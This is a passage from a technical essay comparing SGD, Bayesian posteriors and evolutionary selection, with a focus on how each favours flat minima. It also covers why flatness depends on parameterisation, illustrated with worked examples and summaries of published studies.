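In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods by the functions they find rather than by their weights. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd from even MNIST digits. Once the network fitted 10,000 training images perfectly, they had it label 100 test images and counted each distinct list of labels as one function. There are about 10³⁰ such lists, and more than half of them contain between 47 and 53 wrong labels.

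They repeated the training a million times from different random starting weights. For comparison, they drew a million functions from an approximation to the posterior, the distribution of functions we would get by choosing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the training data. Sampling this way directly would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches a network with infinitely wide layers.

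Random (Bayesian) sampling produced an average test error of 1.61%, compared with 1.88% for SGD. Both methods found the same 913 functions, which made up 97.70% of SGD's results and 99.96% of the Bayesian results. Most of the tendency to generalise was therefore present without SGD, because the architecture maps far more of the weight space to functions that generalise well than to other functions.

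An idealised version of gradient descent, with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, matched SGD less well, finding functions that accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's results. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations with the posterior for other optimisers, including Adam, and on other tasks, such as classifying clothing images and film reviews. Changing the batch size shifted Adam's probabilities slightly, and changing the learning rate could offset this shift.

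The agreement partly results from how the experiment defines a function, as a list of labels for 100 test images. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a list is close to the product of 100 probabilities, one for each label. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same few images, at about the same rates, will therefore assign similar probabilities to a great many functions. Larger test sets or tasks with many possible answers could reveal differences that 100 yes-or-no labels cannot. Mingard and colleagues also cite Wenzel and colleagues, who found larger differences when they sampled finite networks directly instead of using the Gaussian process.

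Even if SGD found each function as often as the posterior does, that would not determine how flat its solutions are, because SGD could still stop at weights that are unusually sharp or unusually flat for the function they implement.

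## Does a preference for flatness require a population?

A preference for flatness does not require a population, although a population can produce one. In a population, fragile genotypes lose more of their descendants to mutation than robust ones, so they become rarer. A single network in training has no competitors, but it can still favour flat regions. It may stay longer where its noise is weak, which is often where the loss is flat, or it may follow an objective that scores each setting of the weights by how well nearby settings perform.

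We can tell these causes apart by testing whether the preference for flatness remains when the population is reduced to one, when the noise is equally strong everywhere, and when no single step is fatal.

| Cause of the preference | Population of one | Equal noise everywhere | No fatal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile genotypes lose descendants | Disappears | Remains | Remains, but can be much weaker |
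| The process lingers where its noise is weak | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| The objective scores nearby settings | Remains | Remains | Remains |

### Fragile genotypes lose descendants

Selection for robustness does not require differences in mutation rate. *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology* illustrates this with two imagined subpopulations, one robust and one fragile, that mutate equally often. More of the fragile subpopulation's mutants die, so its share of the population shrinks.

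In evolution, a preference for flatness requires competitors. In the enzyme experiment by Bloom and colleagues, single-sequence lineages ended up less robust than a large population. When a mutant failed in one of these lineages, the lineage stayed unchanged for that generation. In the large population, the offspring of working mutants replaced the failed ones. After 15 generations, the single-sequence lineages had accumulated an average of 5.6 DNA mutations per gene, compared with 10.3 in the large population. Bloom and colleagues attribute the gap to the large population's greater robustness, but the generations that the single-sequence lineages lost to failed mutants must also have contributed.

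Selection can favor robustness even when mutations are not lethal. Suppose an intact parent leaves two offspring. In a fragile line 40% of these are damaged, and in a robust line 20%. If the damage is lethal, the lines grow by factors of 1.2 and 1.6 per generation, so the robust line's factor is a third larger. If a damaged individual instead leaves one offspring, which is always intact, the long-run factors become 1.68 and 1.82, and the advantage falls to about 9%. If that one offspring is always damaged, the long-run factors are 1.2 and 1.6 again, as if the damage were lethal. The strength of the preference therefore depends on whether damage is inherited as well as on how severe it is.

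A bad step in SGD is like damage that the next generation repairs. It raises the loss, but later steps can bring the weights back, and no competing network has spread in the meantime.

### Lingering where the noise is weak

A random walk on a row of numbered positions shows how a single trajectory can have a preference. The walker leaves position k at a rate rₖ and is equally likely to go left or right. In the long run, it must cross from k to k + 1 as often as it crosses back. If pₖ is the share of time it spends at position k, then

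pₖ rₖ = pₖ₊₁ rₖ₊₁

The walker therefore spends time at each position in inverse proportion to the rate at which it leaves. Suppose it moves once per second in the left half of the row and once every four seconds in the right half. It will spend 80% of its time in the right half, although nothing pulls it there and no step is fatal. If it moved equally often everywhere, it would spend half its time on each side.

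The argument holds only if the walker's speed depends on the position it is leaving. Suppose instead that some moves between positions are slow in both directions. The walker then takes longer to leave the slow region but also enters it less often, so it spends equal time at every position. A single lineage evolving on a neutral genotype network behaves this way, as in the example of the hub and its leaves.

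SGD computes each step's gradient at the current weights, so its noise depends on where the step starts, and its tendency to linger where the noise is weak does not cancel out. A network usually moves least where the loss is flat, because gradient noise tends to be weak there, whereas a lone lineage moves least at fragile genotypes.

Real training also has a slope, but noise can overcome it. Suppose the loss has a maximum at x = 0, and the noise in x shrinks to nothing there. Each step multiplies x by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so on average the slope pushes x away from zero. But one step of each kind multiplies x by 0.9, so after 50 of each, x has shrunk to about 0.5% of its original size. The average over many 100-step runs still grows about 130-fold, but only because of a few runs in which 1.5 came up unusually often.

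Chen, Kunin and colleagues analysed this effect in neural networks in *Stochastic Collapse* (2023). If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, then with most common activation functions every training example gives those weights a zero gradient, so SGD leaves them at zero. If two neurons in a layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. Such settings can attract nearby weights even at a maximum of the loss, if the maximum is not too steep. Raising the learning rate relative to the batch size makes training noisier and allows steeper maxima to attract the weights. The researchers found evidence of this collapse in trained networks, in which neurons had vanished or become redundant. Lingering can therefore make a network simpler, but it favours points with low noise, which need not be flat minima or even minima.

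HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 with large batches, which produce little noise, and then added noise. Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions improved performance on held-out images by only about 2%, even at its best setting. Random errors in the labels improved it by about 15%, enough to match training with small batches.

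They also proved that label noise and Gaussian noise have different effects in a simple model. Its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, where each weight is the square of an adjustable number, and only a few inputs matter. Label noise disturbs each number in proportion to its size, so the unneeded numbers shrink towards zero and stay there. With enough examples and a suitable schedule of learning rates, SGD with label noise very probably finds the right inputs, even from a large starting point. Gaussian noise can fail even when the correct answer is zero for every input. If there are at most a third as many examples as inputs, the solutions that fit the training data extend to infinity, and with Gaussian noise the numbers keep drifting among them and never settle.

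HaoChen and colleagues conclude that noise helps training escape from sharp minima and also draws it towards places where the noise is weaker. Noise that is equally strong everywhere has only the first effect. A Boltzmann distribution still favours wide valleys under such noise, so testing with equal noise removes the tendency to linger where noise is weaker, but not every preference for flatness.

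Lingering can even keep a network from reaching the flattest region. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* compared SGD with Bayesian learning on loss functions of one or two weights. In one of these, a valley of equally good settings led to a single, more degenerate point. When the valley had nonzero curvature in one direction, noise kept pushing the weights up its side, and they zigzagged along it to the most degenerate point. When the valley had zero curvature in every direction, the noise vanished along it, and the runs stopped wherever they reached it, even though no barrier blocked the way to that point. The Bayesian posterior concentrated on the most degenerate point in both cases.

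These examples are far smaller than a real network, but what SGD can reach also matters in a more general theory. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) models late training as diffusion through a porous material. In this model, if SGD settles into a steady state within a region, that state resembles a Bayesian posterior at a different temperature, adjusted for how accessible each part of the region is.

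### Scoring the neighbourhood

A training method can also prefer flatness because its objective rewards flatness. It might minimise the average loss at w + ε, where ε is small Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere, instead of the loss at w. At a minimum, the extra loss is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, so flatter minima score better. The method can test one perturbed copy at a time and discard it, so it needs neither competing networks nor noise that varies with position. A copy that performs terribly raises the average loss but does not end the run.

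The drift along a valley floor in label-noise SGD partly belongs here. At each moment, the network moves as if it were lowering the average loss of a cloud of parameter settings as wide as its own swings across the valley. This drift occurs even when the noise is equally strong everywhere, because it depends on the slope the network encounters as it swings, not on the noise being weaker in flat places.

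### An evolution strategy compared with two other methods

In a version of evolution strategies that Tim Salimans and colleagues popularised in 2017, each training step makes many copies of a network and adds random noise to each copy's weights. The method measures each copy's reward, averages the perturbations weighted by those rewards, and moves the original weights in the resulting direction. Because the noise has a fixed width, σ, the method maximises the average reward of the perturbed copies rather than the reward of the original network.

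In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) first tried the method on landscapes with two variables. One had a ring of high fitness around a hole where fitness was zero. With σ = 0.16, the centre of the cloud settled in the hole because so many of the perturbed copies landed on the ring, whereas with σ = 0.002 the cloud sat at the edge of the hole. On another landscape, fitness rose along a steadily narrowing path, and a wide cloud stopped partway because too many copies would have fallen off the path further along.

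The researchers then trained networks of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk. They compared three methods:

- The evolution strategy used σ = 0.02.
- A genetic algorithm kept 12,501 networks, selected the best 5% and produced mutants of them with σ = 0.00224.
- TRPO, a reinforcement learning method, followed an estimated gradient without adding noise to the weights.

They took ten networks from each method, all with a reward of about 6,000, made 1,000 perturbed copies of each, and ran every copy 100 times. A network's robustness score was the median reward of its copies divided by its own reward. With noise of σ = 0.02, the evolution strategy's networks were significantly more robust than those from either other method (p < 0.01). TRPO's networks were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's (p < 0.01), even when the genetic algorithm's networks were perturbed with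 only the smaller noise they had evolved with.

A population was therefore not enough to make the networks robust. The genetic algorithm's mutations were about a ninth as large as the evolution strategy's noise, because larger ones ruined too many networks for evolution to proceed. Its selection rule may also have let fragile networks survive because, unlike the evolution strategy, it didn't count useless mutants. If only the top 5% survive, a parent with 10% improved mutants and 90% useless ones can beat a parent whose mutants all match its own performance.

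The comparison does not show that the averaged objective caused the whole difference. The methods also differ in how they update the weights, and noise of the same absolute size does less harm to a network with larger weights. The test also used the noise that the evolution strategy had trained with, which gave its networks an advantage.

Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, objected that the contrast with ordinary gradient estimation disappears in large networks. A finite-difference method estimates the gradient by changing the weights and dividing the change in reward by the distance moved. In high dimensions, Gaussian perturbations all have nearly the same length, about σ times the square root of the number of weights. Dividing by the distance therefore barely changes the estimate's direction, and the two methods give nearly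 the same update.

The proof by Raisbeck and colleagues compares methods that use perturbations of the same size. In the humanoid experiment that size is not tiny, since with 167,000 weights and σ = 0.02 a typical perturbation has a length of about 8. Raisbeck and colleagues agree that both methods follow the ordinary gradient only if σ is small. If σ is large, a finite-difference method also follows the gradient of the averaged reward and should have the same preference for robustness. They doubt that training would work well with a large σ, but their proof does not rule it out.

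### Single networks that imitate a cloud

Sharpness-aware minimisation scores a network by its worst neighbour rather than its average one. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, define the objective as the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Finding that point exactly would be too slow, so each training step approximates it:

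1. Compute the gradient on a mini-batch.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill along it.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new point.
4. Return to the original weights and take a normal downhill step using the second gradient.

The method therefore tests one neighbour per step, which requires a second gradient calculation. It reduced one network's test error on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%, and another's on CIFAR-100 from 19.7% to 14.6%. Ordinary SGD was given up to twice as many passes through the data to make the comparison fair. The method improved generalisation, but these results alone do not show that flatness was the cause.

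The worst neighbour can be very different from a typical one, as in the earlier example of a million weights with ten steep directions. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore penalises a few steep directions even when random perturbations of the same length would barely change the loss. In this respect it is a poor model of a population, whose growth depends on all its mutants, not just the worst one.

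Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, proposed an objective that resembles a population more closely. They maximise the local entropy of the weights w:

F(w) = log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖²) dw′

The integral adds up contributions from every other setting w′. A setting contributes more if its loss is low and it is close to w, and γ controls how close it has to be. To estimate the gradient, the algorithm runs a short inner loop of noisy training, typically 5 to 20 steps, held near w by a pull of strength γ. It then moves w towards the average position that the inner loop visited. A single network therefore visits, one after another, the settings that a population of copies would occupy at the same time. The approach grew out of earlier work on groups of networks that train in parallel while staying close together.

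Local entropy gives very bad neighbours less weight than an ordinary average of the loss does. Suppose half of one network's neighbours have a loss of 0 and half have a loss of 100, while all of another's have a loss of 1. The average loss is 50 for the first network and 1 for the second, so averaging strongly favours the second. If all the neighbours are equally close, local entropy favours the first, because the log of the average of exp(−loss) is −0.69 for the first and −1 for the second. A neighbour with a high loss adds almost nothing to the average of exp(−loss), so a still higher loss makes practically no difference. A lethal mutation works in the same way, since the lineage loses one offspring however badly the mutant is broken.

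Chaudhari and colleagues also warn that ordinary smoothing can create a false minimum between two narrow valleys, much as the evolution strategy settled in the hole of the ring. In their experiments, local entropy gave test errors similar to those of other good methods and trained recurrent networks about twice as fast as SGD.

### Self-replicating neural networks

In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) put neural networks into a population that reproduces. Each network had a genotype of 100 bits, which a separate, fixed network translated into program code describing its layers and training settings. Every network started with random weights and learned two tasks by gradient descent: recognising MNIST digits and copying genotypes. It then copied its own genotype to produce offspring. Its accuracy on the digits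 determined its expected number of offspring, and its copying errors were the mutations. A mutation was lethal if the resulting code would not run.

The main experiment followed 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Lethal mutations became rarer, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common. Average robustness also rose. Shvartzman and Ram interpret these changes as survival of the flattest.

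But the design does not isolate selection for robustness, because the mutation rate evolved too. Copies initially carried between 2 and 7 mutations on average, compared with about 0.04 at the end. Fitness was the product of digit accuracy and the share of offspring whose code ran, and better copying raises that share without making the genotype more tolerant of mutations. The fall in lethal mutations might partly reflect the same change, since a mutant with several errors is more likely to be broken than one with a single error. Robustness also had little benefit by the end, when reducing the share of mutations that are lethal by ten percentage points would save only about 0.4% of offspring, given 0.04 mutations per copy.

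Shvartzman and Ram do not describe a comparison population with a fixed low mutation rate, or a contest in which a robust but less fertile network beats a more fertile one as mutation increases. In their experiment, fitness and robustness rose together, whereas survival of the flattest involves giving up some replication speed for robustness. The experiment also does not concern flatness in weight space, because offspring inherited instructions for building and training a network but not its weights.

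*The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* reports an Avida experiment with fixed mutation rates. It combined rates of 0.02, 0.2 and 2 mutations per genome with population sizes of 100, 1,000 and 50,000, and evolved 20 populations under each combination. The researchers measured robustness in the 62 of 180 populations that had evolved the ability to perform all four rewarded logic tasks. Higher mutation rates led to greater robustness (p < 0.001). Population size had no significant direct effect (p = 0.818), but it had an indirect effect that depended on the mutation rate. The experiment did not test a single lineage without rival genotypes, since even the smallest populations had 100 members.

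## Is flatness the same property in genomes and in network weights?

The copying process determines what counts as a small change to a genome, such as a different letter at one position. A small change to a network usually means a short distance in weight space, which depends on how we parameterize the network. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore differ greatly in measured flatness.

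### The rescaling objection

A simple example is a network with two weights that multiplies its input by a and then by b. It should return an input of 1 unchanged, so its loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair of weights with ab = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function. At such a point the Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). One eigenvalue is 0, in the direction tangent to the curve ab = 1, and the other is a² + b².

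The curvature is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each weight raises the loss by 0.0001 on average at the first point and by 0.005 at the second, even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that many ordinary networks have the same freedom. They considered networks of rectified linear units, neurons that pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. If we multiply the weights into such a neuron by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10, the network computes the same function. By rescaling whole layers this way, we can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue as large as we like at any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero. In deep networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once, so a count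 of the sharp directions is no more reliable than a measure of the sharpest one.

Other definitions fail too. The worst loss within a fixed distance also depends on the scaling. At (100, 0.01), a step of length 0.01 can set b to zero, after which the network outputs zero for every input. Defining flatness as the volume of the connected low-loss region fails because that volume can be infinite. The region around ab = 1 gets thinner as a grows, but it never ends and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that the volume is also infinite for networks with one hidden layer, so by this definition all of these networks' minima that have nonzero weights in both layers are equally flat.

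The objection refutes the claim that raw curvature alone determines generalisation, because two networks with the same outputs generalise equally well whatever their curvature. But curvature is still meaningful, because the two networks respond differently to noise in their weights. Biologists take for granted that something similar is true of genomes. RNA sequences that fold into the same shape can differ greatly in how many neutral neighbours they have, and selection for robustness acts on this difference.

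### Scaling the perturbation to the weights

One reply is to perturb large weights more than small ones. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines adaptive sharpness as the worst rise in loss when each weight's change is measured relative to the weight's size. For small perturbations, this amounts to multiplying each Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ by |wᵢ||wⱼ|, according to *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023). In the two-weight network, all four rescaled entries equal 1 wherever ab = 1, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

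Kwon and colleagues compared networks trained with different batch sizes, learning rates and other settings. The rank correlation with the generalisation gap (the difference between loss on new data and on training data) was 0.17 for ordinary sharpness and 0.64 for adaptive sharpness. This advantage did not hold for larger models. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They also point out that adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the outputs. Once a classifier labels all its training data correctly, scaling up its outputs lowers both its loss and its adaptive sharpness without changing any predicted label. Normalising the outputs removes this dependence but did not restore the correlation.

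Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue in *Hide & Seek* that transformers also have symmetries that scaling each weight cannot correct for. In the attention mechanism, which compares different parts of the input, certain pairs of weight matrices matter only through their product, so we can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between them without changing the output. For example, suppose two vectors q and k have loss ½(q·k − 1)². If both are (1, 0), the trace of the scaled Hessian is 2. If we rotate both by 45 degrees, q·k is still 1, but the scaled trace falls to 1. The ordinary trace is 2 in both cases, so here the scaling itself makes the measure depend on a rotation that doesn't affect the output. Da Silva and colleagues treat all equivalent settings as one point and measure sharpness along curved paths between such points. Their measure correlated with generalisation in both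 image and text transformers, more strongly than any earlier measure they knew of.

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) defines relative flatness by combining the Hessian for one layer with the size of that layer's weights. A simpler version in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies a Hessian measure by the squared length of the weight vector. For the weight a in the example, this product is b² × a² = 1 everywhere on the curve.

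Petzka and colleagues also give a reason why their measure should predict generalisation. A proportional change in a layer's weights has the same effect on the output as a corresponding change in the features the layer receives. A flat layer therefore tolerates small changes in those features, which helps on new data if similar features have the same correct label and the training data are representative. The argument covers one layer at a time and assumes the network is at a local minimum.

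Another approach keeps raw sharpness but adds a penalty for large weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that this makes the combined measure more robust, because rescalings that reduce one term often increase the other. In the two-weight network, however, sharpness and the squared length of the weight vector both equal a² + b², so their sum is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). The combined measure is lowest for the balanced network, which can therefore serve as the standard version, but it still gives different values to networks that compute the same function.

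Huang and Deng present local entropy, the objective behind Entropy-SGD, as resolving the ambiguity, but it also depends on scaling, because it measures distance between raw weights. With a pull of γ = 100, the local entropy is about 0.34 lower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1).

### Carrying the metric along

Rescaling moves the network to a different point in the same weight space. Dinh and colleagues also considered changing the coordinates, which keeps the network at the same point but describes it with different numbers. For example, if a single weight w has loss ½w² and we write u = w/10, the loss becomes 50u² and the curvature rises from 1 to 100. A change of coordinates that stretches some regions more than others can reverse which of two minima looks flatter.

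Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trace this problem to a missing metric. A metric, G, is a matrix that assigns a length to every small change of the weights. Most calculations take G to be the identity matrix and leave it out. If we keep G and convert it with H to the new coordinates, the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H at a minimum stay the same. In the example, a change of 0.1 in u is a change of 1 in w, so G becomes 100 in the new coordinates, and G⁻¹H is still 1.

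This solves the renaming problem but not the rescaling one. With the usual metric, G⁻¹H still has a largest eigenvalue of 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), because these are different points. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries to future work. Their result also holds for any metric, so it doesn't determine which one to use. They suggest that in practice the optimiser determines the metric. Plain gradient descent implies the usual one, while Adam implies one based on the typical size of past gradients. Measured this way, Adam's minima were much sharper than SGD's. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) rejects the demand for invariance, arguing that curvature should depend on the parameter space and that each measurement applies only to its own space.

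We can deal with symmetries by merging each set of equivalent weight settings into a single point, which gives a quotient space. For the two-weight network, this leaves only the product c = ab, with loss ½(c − 1)² and curvature 1. But if we used c³ as the coordinate, the curvature would be 1/9, so we still need a metric. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) uses a metric G based on how much the network's outputs on the data change. This is a natural choice, but with squared error and a perfect fit, the Hessian H is proportional to G, so G⁻¹H is the same at every minimum and can't be used to rank them.

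*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) fixes a metric in advance and proves that if SGD is stable at a perfect fit, the trace of the Hessian in the quotient space is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. In a small test, all 11 stable combinations of learning rate and batch size satisfied the bound. But the theorem applies to a version of SGD that moves through the quotient space, while real SGD updates the raw weights.

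Merging equivalent settings also works smoothly only where the symmetries behave regularly, so Dong and Cheng exclude networks in which a neuron has vanished or two neurons compute the same feature. Chen, Kunin and colleagues showed in their work on stochastic collapse that SGD can be drawn to these networks.

### What the learning coefficient leaves out

The learning coefficient λ describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks, and it can be defined without a metric. A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse multiplies small volumes near a point by a factor between two positive constants, so it can change the constant in front of ε^λ but not the exponent λ. Rescaling is such a change, so the local coefficient is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

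The price is that the coefficient ignores how steep a non-degenerate minimum is, although noise of any given size harms a steeper one more.

Changing the architecture can change the coefficient, because such a change is not always a smooth change of coordinates. Suppose the correct value of a weight w is zero, and we replace w with a², as in the model by HaoChen and colleagues. The loss ½w² then becomes ½a⁴, and the coefficient falls from ½ to ¼.

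Estimates of the coefficient also lack its invariance, because the sampler adds equal noise to every weight and pulls the weights back towards their starting point. With nβ = 30 and a pull of strength 100, the formula from the section on Bayesian learning would give about 0.19 at (1, 1) and 0.48 at (10, 0.1), although the true value is ½ at both points.

### What happens when we re-encode a genome

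Suppose that at one position of an RNA genome the letters A and C both work, while G and U are lethal. If A is equally likely to mutate into each of the others, a third of its mutants at this position survive. If the copying enzyme produces C ten times as often as either G or U, 83% (10/12) survive. So a genotype's flatness depends on how often each error occurs as well as on which errors are possible.

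Suppose we now write each letter as two bits, with A = 00, C = 01, G = 10 and U = 11. If we change only the notation, the molecule still mutates letter by letter. The mutation probability Qᵢⱼ between any two genotypes stays the same under their new names, so the quasispecies grows at the same rate as before.

But suppose a digital organism really stored its genome this way and its copying errors flipped single bits. A could then mutate only into C or G, so half of its mutants would survive. If we swapped the codes for C and U, none would survive, because A could mutate only into G or U. The populations would evolve differently even though the working letters are the same in every version.

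The mutation probabilities therefore play much the same role for genomes that the metric plays for networks. Renaming the genomes is harmless if we keep the same mutation probabilities between them; otherwise we are describing a different process.

### SGD is not indifferent to scaling

The same is true of gradient training. With a learning rate of 0.1, training is stable only where the curvature is below 20. The two-weight network settles near (1, 1) if it starts there. If it starts at (10, 0.101), the error grows about ninefold in each of the first few steps, and training diverges.

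Between these extremes, training can move from one equivalent network to another. One run starts at (5, 0.202), where the loss is 0.00005 and the curvature is about 25. The product ab swings around 1 with growing amplitude, and the loss climbs to about 8. After about 20 steps the swings die down, and the weights settle near (3.6, 0.28). The network again computes the correct product, but the curvature is now about 13.

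*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports similar behaviour in a network trained on MNIST digits. Rescaling the network's weights made the measured sharpness spike. The steep gradients then drove SGD away from the weight settings with zero training error, but it soon returned to nearly the same function. So very sharp versions of a good network exist, but SGD will not necessarily stay at one.

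Changing coordinates can remove the instability. If we write a = 10u and b = v/10, the loss is ½(uv − 1)² and the point (10, 0.1) becomes (1, 1). Gradient descent on u and v with the same learning rate is stable there. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that plain gradient descent in new coordinates is a different process unless we also convert the metric. Once we fix the update rule and its variables, the curvature of 100 is a real property of how the network responds to training.

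### Flatness relative to a process of change

This suggests defining flatness relative to a stated process. Let K(w → w′) be the probability that the process changes w into w′. The flatness of w is then the average performance of w′, weighted by K and compared with the performance of w. Renaming the points doesn't change their flatness if we rename them in K as well. Two networks with the same outputs can still differ in flatness, as they should if the process affects them differently.

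Several familiar measures fit this definition. For genomes, K is the probability of each copying error. If a mutant scores 1 when it keeps its fitness and 0 otherwise, the average score is the share of neutral mutants. For weights, Gaussian noise of equal variance on every weight gives the trace of the Hessian (up to a constant factor), and noise proportional to each weight gives the average form of adaptive sharpness.

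Judging flatness by one step of the process itself works less well for SGD. SGD takes no step at a perfect fit, so (10, 0.1) counts as perfectly flat. The instability appears only over several steps, after something displaces the weights. Genomes have a similar problem, because a lineage's success depends on the mutants of its mutants.

### Where the two sides still differ

Sequence space has no curvature because a mutation must change at least one letter. Lowering the mutation rate makes mutations rarer but doesn't reduce the damage each one does. In a network, we can make the noise on a weight as small as we like, so second derivatives describe its effect.

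Mutations are often lethal, so the choice of flatness score matters. Suppose half of one genotype's mutants are dead and half are unharmed, while all of another's replicate at half speed. The two genotypes score the same on average mutant fitness, but the first scores higher on the fraction of mutants that are neutral. Franklin and colleagues' flat genotypes have a surplus of lethal mutants, which makes them flat by one score and fragile by another. When a network's flatness is scored by the average rise in loss, there is no natural equivalent of a lethal mutation.

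Genomes can also change length, as they do in Avida. If a program has 100 instructions and changing any of 60 of them is lethal, adding 100 idle instructions halves the share of lethal mutations from 60% to 30%, so the genotype looks flatter. But it also doubles the number of mutations per copy. With an error rate of 0.5% per instruction, about 74% of copies avoid a lethal mutation either way. Comparisons between genomes therefore have to use lethal mutations per copy. Training normally keeps the number of weights fixed, but comparing networks of different sizes raises a similar problem, because adding weights that do nothing lowers the average eigenvalue but not the trace.

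Loss landscapes have a feature that sequence space lacks. *Asymmetric Valleys*, by He, Huang and Yuan, reports directions in which the loss rises slowly on one side of a solution and steeply on the other. In one direction from a trained image network, at distances between 0.6 and 2.0, the slope was below 0.03 on the gentle side and above 0.45 on the steep side. They found such directions for all five architectures they tested, on four image datasets. The Hessian can't detect this asymmetry, because its estimate of the rise in loss is the same for equal steps in opposite directions.

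SGD takes smaller steps on the gentle side, where the slope is smaller, so it spends more time there. The average of the weights over a training run is therefore displaced towards that side. He and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, such a point has lower expected loss on new data than the exact minimum. The main one is that the test loss looks like the training loss shifted by a random amount, equally likely to go either way. In one direction they examined, shifting the test curve by 0.4 cut its largest mismatch with the training curve from 0.22 to 0.03.

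A weight can go up or down by the same amount, and the sign of the change can matter as much as its size, because the loss may rise more steeply on one side than on the other. Noise that is equally likely to have either sign moves the weight in both directions, so its effect depends on both slopes, while the effect of an update that keeps the same sign depends on only one. Mutations have no equivalent of sign, since changing an A to a C at one position does not define an equal change in the opposite direction.

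## Which parts of the comparison are exact mathematics?

Natural selection without mutation follows the same equation as Bayes' rule. If mutation is rare, the long-run behaviour of a population also has the same form as a Bayesian posterior. Both matches are exact under certain conditions, which exclude survival of the flattest because it needs frequent mutation. Evolution with frequent mutation, Bayesian learning and SGD each penalise curvature by their own formula, and the three formulas can rank the same solutions in three different orders.

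### Selection without mutation is Bayes' rule

Suppose 50% of a population belongs to type A, 30% to type B and 20% to type C, and that their members leave 1, 2 and 4 offspring each. The average is 1.9. In the next generation, each type's share is

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

which gives 26%, 32% and 42%. This is the discrete replicator equation.

Now let A, B and C be competing hypotheses with prior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose we observe evidence that is twice as probable under B as under A, and four times as probable under C as under A. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. The posterior probabilities are again 26%, 32% and 42%.

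Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), matched the replicator equation to Bayes' rule term by term. Bayes' rule is the special case in which a type's fitness doesn't depend on how common the other types are, because the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis doesn't depend on how much the learner believes the others. Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), independently found the same match and described Bayesian updating as natural selection "without variation, in a fluctuating environment". Each new data point acts as one generation's environment, so a learner that has seen n data points corresponds to a population after n generations.

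Such a population can still favour a wide peak. If the founders are spread evenly over the landscape, more of them start near the top of a wide peak than near the top of a narrow one, which gives their descendants a head start in numbers. This advantage does not come from robustness, because every child is identical to its parent and so the quality of the neighbouring genotypes has no effect on how fast a line grows.

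### Rare mutation gives a tempered posterior

The second match is the Sella-Hirsh distribution. In the more general form that Haldane and colleagues use, the share of time that a population spends at genotype i is

P(i) = π₀(i) fᵢ^ν / Z

Here π₀(i) is the share of time it would spend at i under mutation alone, f is again fitness, and ν is again the exponent that grows with population size. A tempered posterior multiplies a prior by the probability of the data raised to some power. The two expressions are identical if π₀ is the prior and ν log f is the tempered log-probability of the data.

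| Bayesian learning | Selection without mutation | Drift with rare mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Shares of the founders | Share of time under mutation alone |
| Amount of data | Number of generations | Population size |
| Posterior | Shares in the current generation | Share of time in the long run |

The amount of data corresponds to time in the first match and to population size in the second, so we can't combine them into a single set of correspondences. The posterior describes many genotypes that exist at once in the first match, and one nearly uniform population at many different times in the second.

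The second match holds only under the conditions of the Sella-Hirsh distribution, which include rare mutation. Haldane and colleagues estimate that for a stretch of 10 letters in a population of 1,000, the mutation rate must be far below 1.4 per 100,000 letters. When they simulated higher rates, the formula overestimated the fitness of poor binding sites. At very high rates, the population approached the distribution that mutation alone would produce. The match therefore does not hold at the high mutation rates that survival of the flattest requires.

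### Exact matches that include mutation

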